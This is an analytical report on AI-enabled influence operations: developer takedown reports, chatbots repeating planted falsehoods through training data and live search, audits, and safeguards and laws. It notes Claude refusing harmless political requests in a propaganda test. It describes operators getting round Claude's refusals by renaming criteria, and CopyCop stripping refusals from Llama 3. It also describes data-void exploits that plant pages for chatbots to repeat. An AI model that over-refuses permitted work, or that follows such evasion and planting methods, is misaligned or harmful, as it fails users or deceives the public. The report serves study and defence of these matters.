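The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking US trade policy. One operator called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with criticism. Connected accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, though OpenAI's models had apparently not written those posts. OpenAI rated this activity Category One and found no meaningful breakout in either campaign.

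OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it depends on data centres and was itself a target. It acknowledges that the campaign took up concerns about energy prices that Americans already had. Those concerns aren't false just because fake accounts repeated them, and the accounts had almost no audience, so they can't explain why other people share the concerns.

### False institutes and false journalists

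RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI blocks Kremlin-linked propaganda network using ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Russian operators had used ChatGPT earlier in the year for simple jobs, writing posts and comments for a propaganda network called Rybar. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a much more ambitious operation that promoted the International Burke Institute (IBI). The institute's website presented it as a community of experts based in Israel.

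Users in Russia had ChatGPT write social media posts advertising IBI's articles, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. They also promoted IBI's "sovereignty index", which rated countries in a way that flattered Russia. ChatGPT did not write the articles. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong authors' names. A paper on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had failed to translate the Russian word for traffic light.

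IBI's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Fortune (2026) found that one listed author had not known the site was using her name, and that others had died before IBI existed. IBI maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. Its posts typically got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

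In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt, a former director of the US government's centre on foreign influence, considers the false institute more significant than its reach. Brandt cites Meta's finding that the operators also tried to place invented papers by invented authors on real academic sites. A false institute with a respectable history could certainly be useful later, but that is a prediction, and exposure has probably ended this one's usefulness.

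In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that had progressed further. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", targeted Latin America and appears to have controlled the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora there. The centre hired local researchers through a fictitious manager, Mia Clark, and they apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many containing original research.

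The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI said that in most cases it did not see them creating campaign content. However, Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts of fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a recording in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, which the government denied.

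The operators also told their superiors that they had posed as education officials in Peru and instructed schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. OpenAI confirmed that articles about the events appeared in the media, and one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the highest rating it had given an operation it disrupted.

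In some reports, the operators exaggerated their successes or claimed credit for things they had not done. OpenAI's evidence was unusually detailed, but it came from people with a motive to lie to their employer. The published articles and official denials are better evidence than the operators' account of how they brought these about, but they don't show how many people believed the stories.

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists and offered their articles on the US-Iran conflict to real publications. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, prepare pitches to editors and draft internal reports. OpenAI found almost 100 articles, including republished ones, in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that figure does not measure how many people read the articles. The comments that the operators generated for social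 media attracted little attention.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the Iranian operation was rated four and that few of OpenAI's cases rise above one or two. Both October operations got past those levels by using people or publications that already had some credibility. OpenAI writes that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

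### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers dating frauds and spying as well as nine influence cases. The attributions in this table are Anthropic's.

| Who ran it | Main uses of Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, staff management, forged documents | 4 |
| People supplying Russian state media | Rewriting and translating news, broadcast captions | Not rated |
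| Staff of three Iranian state bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, multilingual posts | 3 |
| Person working for officials of the United Arab Emirates | False human rights reports, UN testimony | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news supporting the Awami League party | 3 |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Turkish technology company | Software for about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysia | 2 |
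| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation, profiles, posts | 2 |
| One person in Kenya | Political tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |

The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages through its network, changing their political slant to suit whoever was paying. Most got little response. The agency designed them to rank well in search engines, so assistants that search the web might also find them. Anthropic found that operations reached the widest real audiences when operators could use state media. A Russian broadcaster, for example, can spread its news through its own channel without relying on convincing fake readers to share it.

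The Central African case shows how much routine administration an assistant can take over. The coordinator had Claude draft contracts requiring journalists to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and write criteria for scoring their articles. The operators did the scoring themselves, then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the coordinator gave them neutral names and kept using them. When the coordinator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

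Refusals in these cases usually changed an operation without ending it. But an operator who gives up after a refusal leaves little to investigate, so published cases probably understate how often refusals end an operation.

The coordinator belonged to Politology, a successor to the influence branch of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary force. Russia's foreign intelligence service now controls Politology. Much of the material aired on Radio Lengo Songo, a station Wagner created, so Category Four is a slightly high classification, though local news outlets also carried some of the material.

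Anthropic discovered the operation through a tip from INPACT (2026), a group that investigates Wagner's networks. INPACT had obtained invoices showing that a senior Politology figure in the country paid a little over €20 a month each for basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions.

### Operations that cultivated relationships

Anthropic's first threat report, in spring 2025, described an "influence-as-a-service" business that used Claude to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook. The business served several clients with different political aims. Claude wrote replies and also decided when each persona should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. Nothing they posted went viral, but the operator seemed to care more about sustained contact.

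The operation tried to combine relationship-building with political influence, but the relationships were shallow, consisting of likes and public replies. Anthropic did not show that anyone grew attached to a persona, confided in it or changed their mind because of it. Users had no reason to think the personas were AI, so the case is closer to romance-baiting than to exploiting attachment to an AI companion.

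In a case from the September 2026 report, Anthropic linked the operators to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. They had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. The operators also used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran, and sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

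These operators used trust that a human had already earned instead of slowly building their own. The contacts had more reason to believe the sender than a stranger's followers would have, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they believed the headline or acted on it. No case includes both a bond that the AI itself built and a measured change in political belief.

Spies have more incentive than propagandists to spend time on one person. Anthropic also describes a Chinese operator who could not speak Arabic and used Claude to run several days of recruitment conversations with people in Syria. The operator wanted to buy information about Uyghur armed units and looked for people who were under financial stress or separated from their families. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), an earlier China-linked operation claimed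 to use social engineering "to recruit intelligence sources". Both cases fit the analysts' expectation that relationships are more useful for targeting chosen individuals than for influencing a whole population, though neither account shows that anyone agreed to spy.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Developers' reports can't easily show how AI changed an operation, because developers have no record of the operator's work before the operator became a customer. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*) compared one outlet's work before and after it adopted AI. The outlet, DCWeekly, was a website that posed as American news and belonged to a Russian-linked disinformation network. In September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' stories.

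The site then published more articles on a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment by Wack and colleagues, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This is better evidence than a developer's sample of posts, although it concerns only one site. DCWeekly was not randomly assigned to use AI, so new money or staff might also explain some of the growth. The experiment measured what people thought of articles researchers gave them, so it can't show that the extra articles attracted more readers.

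The network later stopped depending on OpenAI. Recorded Future, a security company, calls the wider operation CopyCop and reported in 2025 that it had added at least 200 websites since March of that year. By then CopyCop was running versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines, altered to remove refusals, so OpenAI had no account to ban. Llama 3 was far from the best model available in 2025, but it was good enough to rewrite news stories.

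INPACT's *Breached* (2026) draws on hundreds of leaked documents, including memos written after journalists exposed the Politology network that February. The network's managers saw AI services as a possible source of further leaks, so they told staff to remove identifying details from anything they entered and decided to run models on the network's own hardware. OpenAI says that a Chinese strategy for online operations also emphasises locally run Chinese models. But the two Chinese campaigns OpenAI reported in June used ChatGPT, so operators don't always follow the strategy, perhaps because ChatGPT is the better product.

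### Saved labour or visible failures?

In these cases, AI may mainly have saved labour in campaigns that few people saw. Laboratory conversations with AI can change opinions by several points, but most of these operators never got a stranger to have such a conversation. They used assistants to translate, edit, write code and report to managers, but still had the problem of attracting an audience.

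Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, found in earlier leaked documents that Politology often spent more than $300,000 a month on placing articles. If writing took up 10% of a campaign's budget (an invented figure) and AI did all of it free, the operator could buy only about 11% more of everything else (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). The saving would matter much more to somebody like the person in Bangladesh, who had little staff or money but could produce invented news in large batches.

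Developers may be catching the operations that fail while successful ones stay hidden. A developer sees only the activity on its own services, and a careful operator can avoid them or divide the work among several companies' tools. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after an earlier exposure and used other companies' tools to make videos. OpenAI could see only part of the production process and had to learn about the rest from other sources.

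Even a good detection system can make influence operations seem less successful than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 operations are careless and fail, while 20 are careful and succeed. If developers catch half of the careless ones and a tenth of the careful ones, they find 40 failures and two successes. About 95% of the operations they know of failed, even though a fifth of all the operations succeeded. These numbers are invented, but the same bias would arise wherever skill helps an operator both persuade people and avoid detection.

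Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, which should make the published operations look more impressive than the rest. Successful operations may also be easier to find because they attract journalists and official denials, as Dark Clark did. When a developer bans an account before a campaign has built an audience, the campaign's low rating partly reflects the ban and doesn't show that the campaign would have failed without it.

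Evidence from outside the developers is the best check on these biases, and so far it supports the view that AI mainly saves labour. Politology is an experienced organisation controlled by an intelligence service, but the leaked documents show that its 2024 campaigns had mixed results and that it habitually overstated them to Moscow. DCWeekly published more articles after adopting AI, but they did not become more persuasive. Neither source rules out a successful operation that nobody has leaked or noticed, and Dark Clark shows that an AI-assisted operation can reach the mainstream.

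The developers' reports may also become less informative. If more propagandists run models on their own machines, OpenAI and Anthropic could report fewer operations while the real number rises. Investigators would then have to start from the published material, as they did with DCWeekly, or wait for another leak.

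## Chatbots that repeat planted falsehoods

A propagandist can also plant a false claim where chatbots will pick it up and repeat it. This does not require a chatbot account, so the developer cannot stop it by banning one. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether anyone has caused it deliberately, much of it because they ask the chatbots different questions.

### Training data and live search

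Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways, the slower of which is through training. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects the page containing the planted text, and a developer includes the copy in the training data for its next model. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to repeat the claim. This usually takes months, and a claim that appears on only a handful of pages out of billions may have no effect.

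Live search is the fast way for planted falsehoods to reach a chatbot's answers, and it leaves the model unchanged. When somebody asks a question, the chatbot queries a search engine, adds text from some of the results to the conversation and writes its answer from that text. A page can affect answers as soon as the search engine lists it, sometimes within hours of being published.

"LLM grooming" means flooding the web with a claim so that models absorb it through training or web search. A data void is a subject on which little reliable text exists. If only Russian state media report the capture of a village, a chatbot that searches for the village will find only their version, whether or not anyone intended to influence chatbots.

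Governments can shape training data just by controlling their own press. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported audits from 2023 and 2024 in which commercial models were more positive about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the team, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media more often, though a model can reproduce a phrase without its answers favouring the message.

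Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much state media is in the web collections that developers train on. Government-controlled outlets supplied about 0.14% of English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025. Over the same period, all state media, including independent public broadcasters, fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% to 93%. The jump in that share at the end of the period came mostly from independent outlets blocking crawlers. Small languages are more exposed. State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, more than half of them from controlled outlets.

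### The Pravda network

The dispute over grooming began with the Pravda network, a group of Moscow-based websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in a year. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on claims the network had spread, and reported that they repeated them a third of the time. For example, according to UNITED24 Media, four of the ten said that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. A Russian influence group known as Storm-1516 had staged a video of the burning.

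In *AI and Data Voids*, NewsGuard editor Sadeghi (2025) presents the company's case that this was deliberate. She argues that the network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week to reach machines, not people. She quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, who told a Moscow meeting that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

That October, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published a much lower figure in their *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* Some details of NewsGuard's test in this comparison come from Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025).

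| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2025 | April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false claims | 13 questions, 10 of them on obscure claims |
| Repeated or supported the claim | 33% of answers | 5% of 416 answers |
| Cited Pravda sites | 7 of the 10 chatbots | 8% of answers |

The questions probably explain much of the gap. In a June 2024 audit, NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as someone who already believed it, and as a "malign actor" who wanted help spreading it. The third tests whether a model will write falsehoods for a propagandist, not whether it misleads an honest user. If the Pravda audit followed the same design, a chatbot that obeyed every malign request and answered everything else correctly would still have scored 33%.

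Scoring also affects the results. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard grouped claims that chatbots endorsed with claims they flagged as disinformation, and did not publish its full questions or scoring rules. But Sadeghi writes that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact. Without the full questions and scoring rules, nobody outside NewsGuard can settle this disagreement or work out how much of the gap each difference explains.

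The 5% figure also has weaknesses. The 416 answers come from only 13 questions, which the researchers put to each chatbot eight times. Nearly all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot, so the low average hides one chatbot that cited the network in up to a third of its 104 answers. But only four of the 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The two sides agree more than one would expect from their headline figures. All 34 citations came in response to obscure questions rather than questions about widely debunked claims. Sadeghi likewise reports that chatbots did well on the massacre in Bucha, which the world's press had covered, and badly on subjects that few reliable outlets had covered.

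Alyukov and colleagues disagree with NewsGuard mainly about the cause. They argue that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions, not just obscure ones. This is a good argument against grooming through training data, but a weaker one against grooming through search, because a flood of articles would also have the most effect where nothing reliable competes with it. They reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on them, whereas Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. But the network's operators may well hope to influence chatbots and succeed only where nobody else has written anything. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells AI companies data for blocking such claims. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary.

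### One page can be enough

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) at New York University Abu Dhabi created data voids, published a single page on each of 56 subjects, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The chatbots used material from the page, or at least linked to it, in 31% of answers. When they did, they added a warning only 26.8% of the time. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

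If one page can do this, an operator doesn't need 3.6 million, which supports the view that a lack of other sources on a topic matters more than the number of planted pages. But Guerra and colleagues assumed that the user had already heard the unusual term and decided to look it up. A real operator would have to get people to do both, and most of the covert campaigns failed to find an audience.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a research organisation, reports higher figures for voids that already exist. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers chatbots' answers to questions about claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere else. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Moscow and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented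 the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers (28% of those that repeated it), and Mistral did so in about 34% (48% of those that repeated it).

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude named Russia's defence ministry as the source and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral, asked eight times, gave answers ranging from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Auditors who ask each question only once could have recorded any one of Mistral's answers.

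GDI also blocked 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches. The sites almost disappeared from the results, but Claude agreed with the claims about as often (13 of 34 answers with the block and 10 without it). The sample is small, but NewsGuard saw something similar in May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same stories from other sources.

### The Talarico video

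Breaking news creates a temporary data void because a false story can circulate for hours before any reporter checks it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated showed a supposed former student accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, until X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516.

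The next morning, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini, the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results and Microsoft's Copilot were all repeating the accusation. The sources that AI Overview cited did not mention it. The chatbots had been asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. By then the literal answer was yes, but an accurate answer would have added that the accusation came from an unverified video. That same day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real man whose name the speaker used said he was not the person in the video.

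The speed points to live search, since no developer retrains a model overnight. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or just benefited from them. The evidence doesn't support the Council on Foreign Relations article's further claim that chatbots helped the story reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The 850,000 people saw the video on social media, and the article gives no figure for how many asked a chatbot about it or how many believed the answer.

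### Audits of 2026 models

Audits of current systems produce failure rates from 4% to 90%, mostly because they count different things.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July test in which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. They left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines, which were counted as failing if every relevant link on the first page repeated it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories it summarised. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

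de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put disputed claims about American elections, such as voting by noncitizens, to six models in June. No model affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time in English. Officials and reporters have written about these controversies for years, so they are close to the opposite of a data void. The same models did worse on plain questions about how to vote, where 12% of English answers and 18% of Spanish ones were outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for election day. On these subjects, a voter was more likely to be misled by an ordinary mistake than by a planted claim.

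At the other extreme, the newsletter Anchor Change reports that the company Forum AI found material flaws in 90% of chatbots' answers about the midterm elections. The newsletter's author is one of Forum AI's experts. Forum AI counted factual errors, partisan lean and citations of state-controlled media as flaws, so an answer could be flawed without containing anything false.

| Audit | What the questions were about | What counted | Rate |
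|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Well-known election controversies | Affirming the claim | 4% or less |
| NPR | Recent foreign falsehoods | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Presenting the claim as true | 20% and 34% |
| Guerra and colleagues | Voids the researchers had filled | Planted page used, cited or listed | 31% |
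| Anchor Change | The midterm elections | Any material flaw | 90% |

Fact checks add reliable information where there was little, but they don't always stop chatbots from repeating a false claim. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got false answers from several models both before and after it published articles on the claims.

### Do chatbots misinform voters?

An audit estimates how often a chatbot repeats a falsehood when somebody asks about it. It can't show how many people ask or what they believe afterwards. As an invented example, suppose one user in 10,000 asks about a planted story, a quarter of the answers present it as true, and a fifth of the people who get those answers believe it. Out of a million users, five would believe the story because of the chatbot. The share of users who ask could be far higher in the week of a scandal.

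Auditors also tend to use new accounts and ask a single question, while real users have histories and argue back. Exposure to planted claims depends on the product too. De la Fuente and colleagues cite surveys in which about 10% of Americans got news from chatbots but 60% read AI summaries of search results. The summaries did worst in NPR's test, so they probably expose more people than chatbots do.

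The best evidence on belief comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the July 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks. When a different question listed possible sources of political news, only 9% chose chatbots. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes the 13% as seeking information directly relevant to their vote. That is a little strong, since the question covered current affairs of any kind.

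The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. In both groups, belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell. The chatbot users finished slightly faster.

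Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search engines worked equally well, but their data rule out only a large difference, not a modest one. On their scale, research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26. The estimated advantage of chatbots was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. By the researchers' own standard, the whole range had to fall between −0.05 and 0.05 to show that the two were practically equal.

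In further trials, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference to how well people told true statements from false ones. This result is only partly reassuring, because the persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random. Its effects on belief in true and false statements could have cancelled out, which wouldn't happen with a chatbot that always took the propagandist's side.

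Reliable text on the four subjects was also plentiful, and the chatbots were older ones that did not search the web. The trials are good evidence that asking a chatbot about a familiar political issue doesn't usually leave people misinformed. They didn't test what happens when someone asks about a day-old video and the chatbot bases its answer on the only pages that mention it.

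## Safeguards and laws

Most safeguards act on an assistant or on the account using it, so they do little against an operator who plants falsehoods on the open web. A developer can keep suspect sites out of an assistant's searches, but this made little difference in GDI's small test. Safeguards can do more against ghostwriting, fraudsters who have an assistant pose as a human, and whoever controls a companion service.

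### Refusals and bans

Refusal training can stop a ghostwriter or fraudster who asks a well-guarded model for something plainly harmful. How well it works depends on the developer. In July 2026, models' rates of compliance with requests for state propaganda ranged from 9% to 91%. Refusal training does little against romance-baiting, where each message is harmless on its own, or against the owner of a companion service, who can pick a model that doesn't refuse.

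A developer's written rules also don't guarantee how its models behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should act, prohibits their use for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the October 2026 revision left these prohibitions unchanged. But when *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against such published rules, GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. In the main comparison, each company's own model judged the replies, so any blind spot shared by the judge and the tested model would have gone unnoticed.

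Refusals also hinder people with legitimate requests. Claude models fully carried out only about 70% of the harmless political requests in the same propaganda test. OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for campaigning and lobbying, which probably hurts a council candidate with no staff more than a party that can pay consultants.

Account monitoring can catch misuse that a model doesn't refuse, because investigators look for patterns across many requests that each look innocent. It works against ghostwriters, fake humans and companion apps if they run on a model the developer hosts. Anthropic's discovery of a dating network with more than 4,700 AI personas shows that it can work against a large operation. But a banned operator can switch to another model, as CopyCop did with altered copies of Llama.

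An operation banned by an AI developer also keeps its audience on social media. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that some AI-generated posts had received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It thought the difference was more likely due to the popularity of the accounts that posted them than to the use of AI. OpenAI can't close an account on X or Telegram, so a social network may hurt an operation more by removing a popular propaganda account than a developer does by banning the person who generated the posts.

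Monitoring reduces users' privacy. The systems that let a company find a propagandist's chats also give it access to everyone else's, including what people have confided about their marriages and health.

### Telling people they are talking to an AI

Disclosure is most useful when software is posing as a person. Someone who learns early that the woman texting them is a chatbot is much less likely to send her their savings. But a fraudster won't disclose this, and a model instructed to pose as a human probably won't either. A legal duty to disclose therefore mainly affects businesses that regulators can find, such as the studio that advertised its AI-filled dating apps as fully human.

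Telling users that a companion is an AI does almost nothing to protect them from its hidden political slant, because they already know. Telling them who controls it might help more, since suspicion about a chatbot's motives seems to make it less persuasive.

Ghostwritten material needs a different kind of label. OpenAI supports C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to images, video and other files, and has backed related state bills in Florida and California. Such a record could help a reporter check a supposed leak, but people can strip it from a file, and text copied from a chat window doesn't carry one.

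For most users, disclosure costs no more than a line at the top of the screen.

### Weaker bonds and shorter memories

Training a model not to encourage dependence reduces the number of attached users whom an operator could later exploit. It can't restrain an owner who controls the training and wants users to become attached. It might limit an intruder who can change only the system prompt, though OpenAI's published tests don't cover this case.

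A model's manner affects attachment, but it is less clear that changing it would prevent harm. JCOTS found little scientific evidence of a general causal link between design features and emotional harm, and OpenAI's newer voice models did no better on prompts from real users. The campaign for GPT-4o's return suggests that some users would also lose something they value.

Limits on memory and stored transcripts protect users mainly against spying, because nobody can steal a transcript that the company has deleted. They would probably do little to weaken persuasion, since neither memory nor personal information made much difference in the experiments. The limits also inconvenience users, who may have to explain a divorce, for example, again in each conversation. Deletion also makes it harder to detect propagandists, because investigators need old conversations to recognise a pattern.

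### OpenAI's persuasion category

For 16 months, OpenAI counted persuasion among the most serious risks its models might pose. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023 to decide whether models were safe enough to release, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each risk from "low" to "critical", and a model that still rated "high" after safeguards could not be released.

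In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as barely "medium" for text and "low" for voice. To test the text, it had people read the model's articles or chat with it about political topics, and compared the effects with those of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o beat the human writing in three of 12 comparisons but was not more persuasive overall. "Medium" therefore meant roughly the level of a competent human writer, and the rating did not prevent the model's release.

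In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the capability that would cause it.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm is "net new", so that nobody could have caused it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
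5. People would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria for its Preparedness Framework, without specifying which ones it failed, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI addresses persuasion through its *Model Spec*, limits on using its tools for campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

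Measurement is unlikely to be the obstacle, since researchers have measured AI persuasion in tens of thousands of people. The third criterion is a more likely obstacle, because a stolen election has no obvious death toll or price. The fifth is arguable, because most of the change in people's opinions fades within months, but the winner of an election stays in office for years.

Critics thought OpenAI had gone too far in dropping persuasion from its framework. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even a "research category", OpenAI's term for risks it studies without yet setting full thresholds. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the first version. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Google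 DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It defines three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release.

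A laboratory test can't show whether a propagandist will find an audience, but it could show that a new model is far more persuasive than the last one, which OpenAI would presumably want to know before release. OpenAI can't monitor people's copies of the two open-weight models it released in August 2025.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the reasons were a new model's skill at cyberattacks and another model's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, not persuasion.

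### China's rules on human-like AI

China has the most detailed rules on emotional dependence. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work assistants and study tools that don't involve such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) provides the full text in Japanese.

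When the draft appeared, Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether it would cover only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots. The exemptions only partly settle this, since someone can use the same assistant for both spreadsheets and comfort.

Providers have these duties concerning dependence:

- They may not pander to users so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships.
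- They may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or make them dependent.
- If they find that a user is becoming over-dependent, they must remind that user, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that the replies come from an AI.
- They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must let users leave easily and may not hold them back by prolonging the conversation.
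- They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

The rule on leaving would forbid the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular companion apps. Another rule, which bears directly on fraud, requires a provider that discovers a user is suffering a major financial loss to step in to help and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers also may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or produce content that tricks people into revealing private information.

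Users can copy or delete their chat history, and providers need separate consent to train a model on sensitive conversations. But providers must also keep legally required logs and collect each user's age and an emergency contact, so the rules add to the personal data that could be stolen.

FDD reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or restructured companion features in response to the rules. This shows that the companies took the rules seriously, but not that their users became less dependent. The largest fine, 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), is trivial for such companies, but the authorities can also order a service to stop operating.

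The rules protect users from companies far more than from the Chinese state. They forbid content that goes against "socialist core values", and they let providers share chat data with third parties where the law allows. An AI companion that follows them could still have a strong political slant in favor of the state's official position.

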